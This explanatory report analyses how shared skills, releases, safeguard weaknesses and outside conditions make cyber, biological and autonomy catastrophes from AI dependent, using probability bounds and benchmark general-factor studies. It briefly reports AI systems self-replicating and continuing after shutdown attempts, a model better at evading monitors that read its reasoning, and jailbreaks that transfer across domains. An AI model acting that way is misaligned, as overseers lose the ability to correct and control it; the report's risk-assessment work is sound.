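# Estimating total catastrophic risk from AI when different hazards depend on the same skills

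## Hazard domains, shared skills and the meaning of total risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of a major disaster. The discussion mostly concerns general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A single model of this kind learns from very large amounts of text and code and can then write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. The companies that build the most capable models usually assess catastrophic harms one class at a time. For example, they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, separately test whether the same model could break into computer networks, and reach a verdict on each. If one ability makes the model dangerous in several classes, adding up the separate verdicts does not give the total risk.

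There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Two hypothetical incidents with the same cause and 40 deaths each would therefore both fall below the death threshold.

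### Hazard domains and capability thresholds

A hazard domain is a class of severe harm that developers or governments assess separately. Three domains recur in most assessments. In the cyber domain, an attacker might use a model to find unknown flaws in an electricity grid's software and cut off power to a whole region. In the biological and chemical domain, a small group with little training might follow a model's advice to produce and release a known pathogen. The autonomy domain covers harm from AI systems that act, spread or speed up AI research without adequate human direction. For example, a system might obtain money and computing power by itself, run copies of itself on rented machines and keep operating after its developer tries to shut it down. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a 2024 safety framework in which Google judged that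 a model able to gather resources and sustain its own copies could, if misused, pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks".

The borders between domains are partly a matter of convention. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that compares the safety practices of AI companies, Meta treats cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as its most urgent areas, while xAI starts from malicious use and loss of control. xAI's division therefore puts a deliberate cyberattack and a deliberate release of a pathogen under one heading. Autonomy has the least settled border of the three. OpenAI had a single category for it until 2025, when it split the category up. It now tracks self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, as closely as biology and cybersecurity, but lists the abilities to act alone over long periods and to survive and replicate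 as subjects for further research.

For each domain, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would bring a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and safeguards are required from the development stage. Each domain also has its own tests and its own description of how harm could occur. This is practical because a test of laboratory knowledge is a poor measure of skill at breaking into a server, and few experts can interpret both kinds of test.

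A threshold measures what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that safety engineers in aviation or nuclear power express risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood, whereas AI developers use capability as a stand-in for risk. Capability leaves out many factors outside the model, including how many people would want to misuse it. OpenAI has also treated models as past a threshold as a precaution, when it could not rule out that they were. Crossing three thresholds therefore does not mean that three disasters are likely.

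### Four kinds of shared driver

A shared driver is a skill, release, safeguard weakness or outside condition that raises the probability of harm in several domains at once. A developer who wants to weaken the link between domains would have to do something different about each type.

The ability to carry out a long task is one shared skill. A model with this ability can keep pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps, detect when a step has failed, identify the cause and try another approach. Customers pay for this. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it advertised a record score on a test of multistep professional work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

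In all three domains that OpenAI tracks, the Critical threshold describes work that a model could not do if it lost track of its task after an hour. In cybersecurity, one way to reach the threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In biology, one way is to complete the whole process of producing a biological threat without human intervention, once someone has connected the model to the necessary equipment. In AI research, the threshold is full automation of the work. A sign of this would be an improvement as large as the one between successive model generations, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

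Still, the ability to finish long tasks is not enough by itself in any domain. A biological attack also needs materials, a laboratory and people to do the physical work, which a better planner does not supply. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology by helping an expert develop a new agent, which depends more on scientific knowledge than on independence. The domains seem to overlap less at the High threshold. In biology, that threshold depends on whether a model gives useful help to a novice, which is closer to good teaching than to independent work, while in cybersecurity it is already largely about automation. So the three domains may have more in common at the Critical threshold than at the High threshold.

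Skill at AI research is a special case because it is a hazard itself and can also increase the others. In another framework that *Unmitigated?* quotes, Amazon warned that automated AI research could speed up the arrival of models more capable in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

**Shared release.** A developer releases one model, so its abilities in every domain reach users together. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold both for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, so ordinary users did not receive all the abilities that the tests had measured. But those safeguards began to matter on the same date in every domain.

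The EU's AI Act similarly defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether its harmful effects can spread "at scale across the value chain" (quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers). That chain includes the companies that build the model into their own products, so a flaw in the model can reach all of them. Of the four kinds of shared driver, release is the one developers control most directly, because they can postpone it or start with a small group of users.

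The same safeguards often cover several hazard domains, so one weakness can affect more than one of them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor them for signs of misuse or deception. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model drops its refusals, and one that works for a question about malicious software may also work for a question about toxins. According to thezvi, OpenAI adjusted the refusals of its GPT-6.2 models after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The company also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

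How much this matters depends on whether the protections fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures always coincide, the chance is still one in ten, and the other nine safeguards add nothing. The example concerns ten protections against one disaster, but the reasoning also applies to one protection against several disasters. OpenAI has identified a more serious version of the problem, in which a model with strong cyber skills that could also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring. This could damage the company's ability to track "all other risks".

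Hazard domains can also share causes that lie outside any model, and the usual example is competition. A company that hurries to match a rival has less time to test for both biology and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, and that it therefore needed tests that could keep up, along with periodic deeper checks. Faster tests are not necessarily worse, but a gap in them would affect every domain they cover. Competition can also lower the standard by which companies judge themselves. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers who compare the extra risk of their model with that of competitors' models. If every developer does this, absolute risk can rise gradually without any of them noticing a large increase.

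Another outside condition is dependence on the same technology. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure. No single developer can remove such conditions by changing its own product.

### Marginal probability and dependence

In probability theory, the marginal probability of a hazard is its probability regardless of whether the others occur. This differs from "marginal risk", which AI companies use to mean the additional risk of a model compared with some baseline. Two hazards are dependent if learning that one has occurred changes the probability of the other.

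In an invented example, over a hundred winter days, a town's trains stop running on five days and its school closes on five. A parent who knows only this should put the chance of a school closure on a given winter day at one in twenty, which is its marginal probability. If the parent then hears that the trains have stopped that day, and heavy snow is the usual reason for both, the chance of a closure is much higher than one in twenty. The stopped trains don't cause the closure, but they are evidence of snow, which does.

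AI hazards could be linked in the same way. Suppose that someone used a new model to carry out a disastrous cyberattack. Even if this did not make a biological attack any easier, it would show that the model was very capable and that its safeguards had failed, so a sensible observer would also raise their estimate of the biological risk. The estimate should rise less if the safeguards had failed only for requests about computer code. How strongly the risks in these domains depend on each other is an empirical question.

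### Three meanings of total risk

"Total risk" can mean at least three things. It can mean the probability of at least one catastrophe in any domain, or the probability of several catastrophes close enough in time to compete for the same hospitals, engineers and officials. It can also mean the expected loss, which is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Someone who only wants to avoid any catastrophe over the next ten years would look at the probability of at least one. An emergency planner has more reason to care about the probability of several together, and an insurer or a finance ministry would probably start from the expected loss.

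Dependence affects the three differently. In the winter town, if snow explains every problem, the trains and the school fail on the same five days and the other ninety-five days pass without trouble. If the causes were independent, the problems would mostly fall on different days, and only about ninety days would be free of them. The common cause therefore makes days with at least one problem rarer and days with both far more common. There are ten problems either way, so the expected loss stays the same if the losses add up. Dependence raises the expected loss too if the problems do more harm together than apart, as when a parent is stranded in the city on the day the school closes.

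This assumes that the marginal probabilities stay fixed. In practice, an assessor who discovers a shared driver may also find that the earlier estimate for each hazard was too low, in which case the chance of at least one catastrophe can rise after all.

Expected loss takes the most information to estimate, since it depends on the size of each harm as well as its probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cautions that every class of AI catastrophe may have its own distribution of losses, and that the averages and extremes of these distributions are unknown. Sienicki and Sienicki go further, declining to estimate a probability of extinction and arguing that the interaction between different routes to disaster does not justify one universal risk equation. This is a fair objection to summarizing all risk in a single number. It has less force against keeping the three totals separate, because we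 can work out which way dependence moves each of them without knowing the exact values.

People making decisions about these systems therefore face three questions. How large is the total risk, in each of its senses, when the hazards share causes? How much is a safeguard worth if it protects against only one hazard? If several crises happened at once, could the available people, tools and institutions handle them all?

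## What probability theory says about dependent hazards

An assessment that treats each hazard domain separately can give, at best, one marginal probability per domain. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years at 10% each for cyber, biology and autonomy. These figures place the chance of at least one catastrophe between 10% and 30%, but they don't determine it exactly because they leave out how likely catastrophes in different domains are to happen in the same decade.

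If the next ten years could unfold in 1,000 equally likely ways, a marginal probability of 10% for each hazard would mean that 100 of those decades contain a cyber catastrophe, 100 contain a biological one and 100 contain an autonomy one. The dependence between the hazards determines how these three groups overlap.

### The range that the marginals allow

If the same 100 decades contained all three catastrophes, 100 decades in 1,000 would contain at least one. The number cannot be lower, since the 100 decades with a cyber catastrophe always count. In general, the probability of at least one event is never below the probability of the most likely event. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same rule to AI: if any one of several conditions is enough to cause a disaster, the disaster is at least as likely as each condition.

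At the other extreme, no two catastrophes ever fall in the same decade, and the three groups cover 300 decades. They cannot cover more, because any overlap reduces the total. The probability of at least one event therefore cannot exceed the sum of the marginal probabilities, or 100% if the sum is larger. For the three 10% hazards, it lies between 10% and 30%.

These limits go back to the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. Salako (2025) explains in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* that they are the best possible. Each limit is reached under some pattern of dependence, so nobody can narrow the range without knowing more than the marginals. Salako extends the limits to the chance that at least two, three or any other number of events happen. He draws each event as a bar on a line that represents all the possibilities, then cuts and moves the bars until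 no further move would increase the part of the line where enough of them overlap.

If three hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade, the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same decade is between zero and 15%. In 1,000 decades there would be 300 catastrophes, and each decade with two or more accounts for at least two of them, so there can be at most 150 such decades. The maximum is lower if one hazard is much more likely than the others. For example, invented probabilities of 20% for cyber, 4% for biology and 6% for autonomy also add up to 30%, but the chance of two or more is at most 10%, because at least one must be a biological or autonomy catastrophe and at most 100 of the 1,000 decades contain one of those. The chance of all three is at most the chance of the least likely one, which is 4% in this example and 10% when each hazard has a 10% chance.

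Independence is one case within these ranges. When events are independent, the probability that they all happen is the product of their marginals. If the three 10% hazards are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%, close to the ceiling of 30%. For rarer hazards, independence comes even closer to the ceiling. With three marginals of 1%, the range is 1% to 3% and independence gives 2.97%.

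If three hazards are each correctly estimated to have a 1% probability, assuming independence can therefore underestimate the chance of at least one catastrophe only slightly, but can overestimate it by a factor of almost three. The chance of all three catastrophes is far more sensitive to dependence. It is one in a million if the hazards are independent, but can be as high as one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times higher.

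### Why the expected number does not change

The 1,000 decades contain 300 catastrophes in total, so the expected number is 0.3 per decade, regardless of how the catastrophes overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki show more generally that the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses in each domain, whether or not the domains are independent.

Adding the expected losses from each domain gives the correct total only under certain conditions, which are easy to break in practice. The losses must be in the same unit and cover the same period, and each harm must count only once. An AI system that spread by breaking into other people's computers could appear in both the cyber and the autonomy estimates, which would overstate the total. Each domain's estimate must also allow for the other hazards happening. If a cyberattack shuts down hospitals and so makes an epidemic deadlier, an estimate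 of biological losses that assumes working hospitals is too low.

A second identity is that the chances of at least one catastrophe, at least two and all three always add up to the expected number of catastrophes. A decade with two catastrophes, for example, counts towards both of the first two chances. For the independent hazards, 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% add up to 30%. While the marginals stay fixed, anything that lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe must raise the other two chances by the same amount in total.

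### The common-driver example

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the three hazards share a driver, such as a model that can carry out long tasks and whose safeguards fail soon after release. Suppose also that the driver has a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Each hazard has a 42% chance of occurring if the driver arrives and a 2% chance if it does not. Once we know whether the driver has arrived, the hazards are independent.

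Each hazard's marginal probability is still 10%. Of the 1,000 decades, 200 contain the driver, and 42% of those, or 84, have a cyber catastrophe. So do 2% of the other 800, or 16. The total is 100 decades out of 1,000, and the calculation is the same for biology and autonomy.

The easiest way to find the chance of at least one catastrophe is to count the decades with none. When the driver is present, the probability that none of the three hazards occurs is 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58, or 19.5%, which is 39 of the 200 decades. When it is absent, the probability is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, which is 753 of the 800. In total, 792 of the 1,000 decades have no catastrophe and 208 have at least one. All three catastrophes occur in 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or 7.4%, of the 200 decades with the driver, which is about 15 decades, and in practically none of the others. The same method gives 62 decades with exactly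 two catastrophes, so about 77 have two or more.

| Illustration: three hazards, each with a marginal probability of 10% | Independent | Common driver | Range the marginals allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 27.1% | 20.8% | 10% to 30% |
| Two or more | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0% to 15% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0% to 10% |
| Expected number | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The figures move in the same direction as in the winter town. Two or more catastrophes are nearly three times as likely as under independence, and all three are about fifteen times as likely. The driver arrived in 76 of the 77 decades with several catastrophes.

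If the hazards depended completely on a shared driver, the figures would move further in the same direction. Suppose the driver has a 20% chance of occurring, none of the three hazards can occur without it, and each has an independent 50% chance if it does occur. Each hazard's overall probability would still be 10%, but the chance of at least one would fall to 17.5%, and the chance of two or more would rise to 10%.

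Banks have long used models with this structure, because many borrowers can fail in the same recession. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) describes the general version, in which the probability of default is uncertain and borrowers default independently once its value is known. The chance that two particular borrowers both default is then the average of that probability squared, and the chance that three particular borrowers all default is the average of its cube. In the common-driver example, the probability is 42% in a fifth of cases and 2% in the rest. Its average is 10%, the average of its square is 3.56%, and the average of its cube is 1.48%, which is the chance of all three hazards, shown rounded in the table.

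### What one event reveals about the others

The example also shows how estimates should change with new information. If an observer learns that the driver has arrived, the chance of each hazard rises from 10% to 42%, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 20.8% to 80.5%, and the expected number rises from 0.3 to 1.26. If the observer learns that the driver will not arrive, the chance of each hazard falls to 2% and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 5.9%. A fifth of 42% plus four fifths of 2% is the original 10%, so an assessor who has already allowed for the driver has no reason to expect the estimate to rise on average.

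Often nobody will see the driver directly. A weakness in a model's safeguards, for instance, may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and then a catastrophe in one domain is the best evidence about the others. Of the 100 decades with a cyber catastrophe, 84 contain the driver, so observing a cyber catastrophe raises the probability that the driver has arrived from 20% to 84%. The chance of a biological catastrophe is then 84% of 42% plus 16% of 2%, or about 36%, and the chance of an autonomy catastrophe is the same.

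A second catastrophe would provide much less new information than the first. It would make the driver almost certain, at 99%, and raise the probability of the remaining hazard from 36% to about 42%. The absence of a catastrophe is also informative, but only slightly. If the ten years pass without a cyber catastrophe, the probability of a biological one during that period falls from 10% to about 7%.

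The cyber catastrophe is only evidence of the shared driver, so an observer who already knew about the driver would keep their estimate for biology at 42%. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this kind of common cause from propagation, where one failure brings about another. If the attackers had also disabled the computers that screen orders for dangerous DNA, the biological risk would rise even for that observer.

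What to do next depends on whether the hazards have a common cause or one catastrophe propagates to another domain. The remedy for a common cause is to find and remove it, perhaps by withdrawing a model. If the harm propagates, it may be enough to protect whatever connects the two domains, such as the screening computers. After a first catastrophe, officials may well not know which explanation is correct, but either would justify raising the estimate for the other domains.

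### Adding a driver and finding one

A shared driver lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, even though discovering one usually makes an assessor more worried. This can seem absurd to a reader who confuses two different comparisons.

The table compares two worlds in which each hazard has the same marginal probability of 10%, so any difference between them comes from dependence alone. This is the right comparison if the assessor's 10% already accounted for the driver, for example because it was an overall judgement about everything that might happen in ten years.

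Now suppose the assessor had tested a model's skills one domain at a time, assumed the safeguards would hold, and estimated each hazard at 2%. The assessor then discovers that the safeguards have a 20% chance of failing in all domains at once. Each hazard's marginal probability rises from 2% to 10%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 5.9% to 20.8%. The chance of two or more rises from about 0.1% to 7.7%, and the expected number from 0.06 to 0.3. The final figures are the same as in the common-driver example, but here every total rises because the original 2% estimates left out the driver.

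What an estimate leaves out matters a great deal. *Dark Speculation* sorts possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. An estimate based only on past events misses the first two groups. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, repeating the process so that events gradually move out of the unimagined group. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

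For shared drivers, a scenario of this kind might follow one failed safeguard through all three domains, and the assessors would have to say whether their separate estimates had included it. *Dark Speculation* argues that the procedure can also correct excessive pessimism, because people give a vague fear less weight once they have to spell out how it would happen. If the assessors concluded that the driver had a 10% chance of arriving instead of 20%, each marginal probability in the example would fall to 6% and the chance of at least one catastrophe to 13.3%.

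Reducing dependence is therefore not a worthwhile aim in itself. If a developer made the three hazards independent while each stayed at 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 20.8% to 27.1%. Removing the driver, by contrast, would reduce all three kinds of total risk, because it would also lower the probability of each hazard.

### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Risk analysts often describe dependence with a single number, the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent events. For two events that have the same marginal probability *p* and a correlation *ρ*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, give the link to the joint probability:

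P(both) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In the common-driver example, both events happen with a probability of 3.56%, *p*² is 1%, and *p* × (1 − *p*) is 9%, so the correlation is (3.56 − 1) / 9, or about 0.28. Dividing the formula for the joint probability by *p* gives the updated estimate for one hazard after the other has occurred, *p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*), which is again about 36%. When the probability of each event is known, the correlation fully describes the dependence between the two.

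With three events this is no longer true. A correlation of 0.28 means that each pair of catastrophes occurs together in about 36 of the 1,000 decades, but these may or may not be the same 36 decades for all three pairs. If they are, no two catastrophes occur without the third, and all three happen in about 3.6% of decades. If the pairs always fall in different decades, all three never happen together.

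| Illustration: marginals of 10% and a correlation of 0.28 for every pair | At least one | Two or more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-driver example | 20.8% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Rare driver that makes every hazard certain | 22.4% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Never all three | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Never two without the third | 22.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The second row also has a common driver. This driver has only a 3.1% chance of occurring, but it makes all three catastrophes certain. Without it, each catastrophe has about a 7% chance. An analyst who looked only at pairs of hazards could not distinguish this case from the original common-driver example, because in both, the probability of each remaining catastrophe rises to 36% after the first. After a second catastrophe, though, the probability of the third is 42% in the original example and 87% with the rare driver.

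Hazards can be uncorrelated in pairs and still be linked as a group. Suppose that three catastrophes all happen together in 1% of decades, and that each happens alone in a further 9%. Every pair then occurs together in exactly 1% of decades, as independence requires, so checking the hazards two at a time would reveal no link. But the chance of all three is ten times the 0.1% that full independence would give. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives limits on the chance of at least one event, or of several, when every pair is independent. These limits give a range rather than a single value.

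Fontana and colleagues calculated how wide the range can be in a larger group, using a portfolio of 100 identical borrowers. Each had a 1.7% chance of default within a year, which is typical of a company with a BBB credit rating. The economists looked for the number of defaults that the portfolio would not exceed in 99% of cases. With only the marginal probability fixed, that number could be anything from 1 to 100. With the correlation also fixed at one sixth, it could be anything from 2 to 55, and a standard lending model with the same correlation gave 29. Three hazards allow less variation than 100 borrowers do. But lenders can estimate a correlation from records of past defaults, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

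Finance specialists have long known that correlation has other weaknesses. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, used counterexamples to show that several common beliefs about it are false. They traced these beliefs to people's habit of working with the normal distribution and its close relatives, for which correlation works well. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) lists two of the mistaken beliefs: that the marginals and the correlation together determine the joint distribution, and that any correlation between −1 and 1 is possible whatever the marginals are.

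The second mistake is easy to make when hazards have unequal probabilities. Suppose that cyber catastrophes have a 20% chance and biological ones 4%, and that a biological catastrophe never happens without a cyber one. No stronger positive dependence is possible with these probabilities, yet the correlation is only 0.41. A reader who assumed that complete dependence always means a correlation of 1 would judge the dependence to be moderate.

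Correlation is also an average over all outcomes, most of which are ordinary. *Asymptotic independence and support detection techniques for heavy-tailed multivariate data* (2019) gives an example in which two quantities have closely related small values but hardly related large ones, so a ranking by correlation overstates an unimportant risk. In another example the reverse holds, and the ranking understates a potentially catastrophic risk. If AI models that score well on cyber tests also tend to score well on biology tests, that is evidence of a shared skill, but it does not show how often rare extremes in the two areas would coincide.

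### When a first crisis lowers later risk

In the common-driver example, hazards are equally likely and independent once the driver is known, so the probability that two of them both occur is the average of a squared probability. That average is never less than the square of the average probability, so the model can produce positive dependence or none, but never negative dependence, where one event makes another less likely.

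Negative dependence could still arise if people react to a first catastrophe. In an invented example, a cyber catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in the first half of the decade, and a biological one has a 10% chance in the second half. If people don't react to the first, the two are independent, so the chance of at least one is 19% and the chance of both is 1%. If governments would instead respond to a cyber catastrophe with strict controls on AI models that cut the biological risk to 2%, the chance of both falls to 0.2%, and the expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.2 to 0.192. The chance of at least one stays at 19%, because the controls come into force only after a catastrophe has happened.

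The protective reaction changes the marginal probability of a biological catastrophe as well as its dependence on a cyber catastrophe. If the marginal probability had stayed at 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been slightly higher, at 19.8%. But biological risk would then have to rise to 10.9% in decades without a cyber catastrophe, and a protective reaction gives no reason to assume this.

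Rare hazards also cannot have a strongly negative correlation. Three hazards that each have a 10% probability and never coincide have a pairwise correlation of only −0.11, and Fontana and colleagues found that for 100 borrowers, each with a 0.3% risk of default, the correlation cannot fall below −0.003. A small negative correlation may therefore reflect very strong negative dependence.

An accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows a reaction of this kind. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes how an electrical fault during tests in September 2008 damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. The flow was much greater than in the worst accident that an earlier safety analysis had considered credible. The laboratory revised its accident scenario, changed its protective equipment and carried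 out new studies of underground workers' safety.

The accident was evidence that the earlier analysis had been too optimistic, which should have raised estimates of the risk, but it also prompted changes that should have lowered them. A first AI catastrophe would probably do both. In the common-driver example, a cyber catastrophe raises the chance of a biological one from 10% to 36%. If the reaction to the cyber catastrophe halved that chance, it would still be 18%. The reaction would have to remove about 72% of the risk to bring it back to 10%, and anything less would leave the dependence positive.

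Whether a reaction could be that effective depends partly on what it acts on. Repairing only the computer networks that the attackers had damaged would leave the biological risk at 36%, while eliminating the driver would reduce it to 2%. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) other people have already downloaded.

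The laboratory also had advantages that governments might lack. It owned the machine, it was dealing with the same hazard before and after the accident, and it could keep the accelerator switched off until the repairs were done. After a cyber catastrophe, governments would have to act on biology or autonomy, which may be the job of different agencies. The catastrophe might even draw staff and attention away from those domains and leave them less protected.

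Smaller incidents can help more than catastrophes can, because people can react to them before any catastrophe happens. Suppose that in half of the decades in which the driver arrives, a minor incident exposes it and the developer removes it in time. In the example, this has the same effect as halving the driver's chance of arriving, so the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 20.8% to 13.3%.

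## Benchmark evidence on whether dangerous skills rise together

The common-driver example assumed that one cause raises the probability of three hazards. General skill could be that cause, and benchmark scores are the obvious place to look for evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software faults to repair, with a standard way of scoring. If one general skill underlies cyber, biology and autonomy hazards, a model that does well on tests for one should do well on tests for the others. Researchers have found a strong general factor in benchmark scores, but mostly in tests of ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding.

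### How much one general factor explains

Psychologists faced a similar question in 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. Researchers now measure such patterns with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. It would capture about a fifth of the variation in five unrelated tests, and all of it if the five scores rose and fell in exact proportion. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for humans at 40% to 60%.

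Early studies of AI models differed on how many factors underlie their abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts 2023 work by Burnell and colleagues, who found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, with work by Ilić, who found only one. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that the main factor explained about 66% of the variation. These studies all predate the models that now cause the most concern.

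Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. For those 19, a single component explained 90% of the variation in scores. After he removed it, scores in competition mathematics and advanced science still tended to rise and fall together, as did scores in arithmetic and coding.

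Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a lower share than Krakauer in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, with the first component explaining about half the variation. The analysis covered tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The gap probably reflects the choice of tests, since Epoch's list also includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch also estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the results look a little more uniform than they are.

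The remaining variation was mostly noise, apart from a weak second component. Models scored high on this component if they were good at working independently on a computer, and low if they were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding agents. The tests of independent computer work are the closest on Epoch's list to the autonomy domain, so the skill behind autonomy hazards may be partly separate from general ability.

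### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

Epoch also combines scores into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula at its core, in which *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *α* describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

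A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

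The formula gives each model a single capability number, so the index assumes a general factor and cannot prove that one exists. The evidence for a general factor comes from how closely that number predicts a model's individual scores, and Epoch AI found that it predicts them very well. The index is also roughly linked to autonomy. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that a five-point increase corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a testing organisation. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability.

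Epoch's researchers distinguish two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers fund work on all of them. The researchers consider the second component slight evidence for the contingent world.

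The difference matters for safety because a developer in the contingent world could stop working on a dangerous skill without giving up the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in October 2026 that filtering the training data of protein models, which are specialised biology tools, was an effective and selective way to limit them. But the limits did not necessarily last if someone else trained the model further, and a general-purpose model's skills may be harder to separate. Even in the contingent world, dangerous skills would keep rising together as long as developers kept funding them all.

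### Why scores that rise over time will correlate

A 2019 model is worse than a 2025 one at arithmetic, translation, writing malicious code and almost any other task, and this alone produces a high correlation between any two of those skills. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own comparison of 15 benchmarks, where the median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, so they would correlate with scores on nearly any other long-running test.

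Suppose that a developer releases five models and that testers score each one on cyber and biology tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Illustration | Cyber score | Cyber gain | Biology score | Biology gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Second model | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Third model | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Fourth model | 55 | 20 | 55 | 5 |
| Fifth model | 60 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

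The gains have a correlation of zero, even though the scores have a correlation of 0.95, which looks like strong evidence of a common cause. Two of the cyber gains were large and two were small, and each pair came with one large and one small biology gain. If the large gains had always come together, the correlation between the gains would have been 1 instead of 0, but the correlation between the scores would have risen only from 0.95 to 1, a difference too small to detect in real data.

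The gains are also closer to what a government needs to know. If a developer's new model is much better than its last at both cyber and biology, both hazards may become possible in the same month. If the large gains come with different releases, the government has some time between them to prepare.

Correlations between gains can also be misleading. Chance affects every score, so a gain includes the random error in both scores used to calculate it. If the true gains in two skills had a correlation of 0.8 but chance caused half of the variation in each measured gain, the measured correlation would be only about 0.4. A model that already scores 98% on a test cannot show a large gain, however much it has improved. Longer intervals between releases also tend to produce larger gains on every test, so the analyst has to allow for the time between models.

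Krakauer instead fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release dates accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. With this trend removed, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. The general factor is therefore not only an effect of release date. But the 19 models include strong and weak ones from the same period, and a company with less computing power will tend to score lower on every test. That would produce a general factor even if the leading company's next model improved in only one area.

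The factor may also be weakening. In his analysis of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He notes that four models are too few to confirm a trend.

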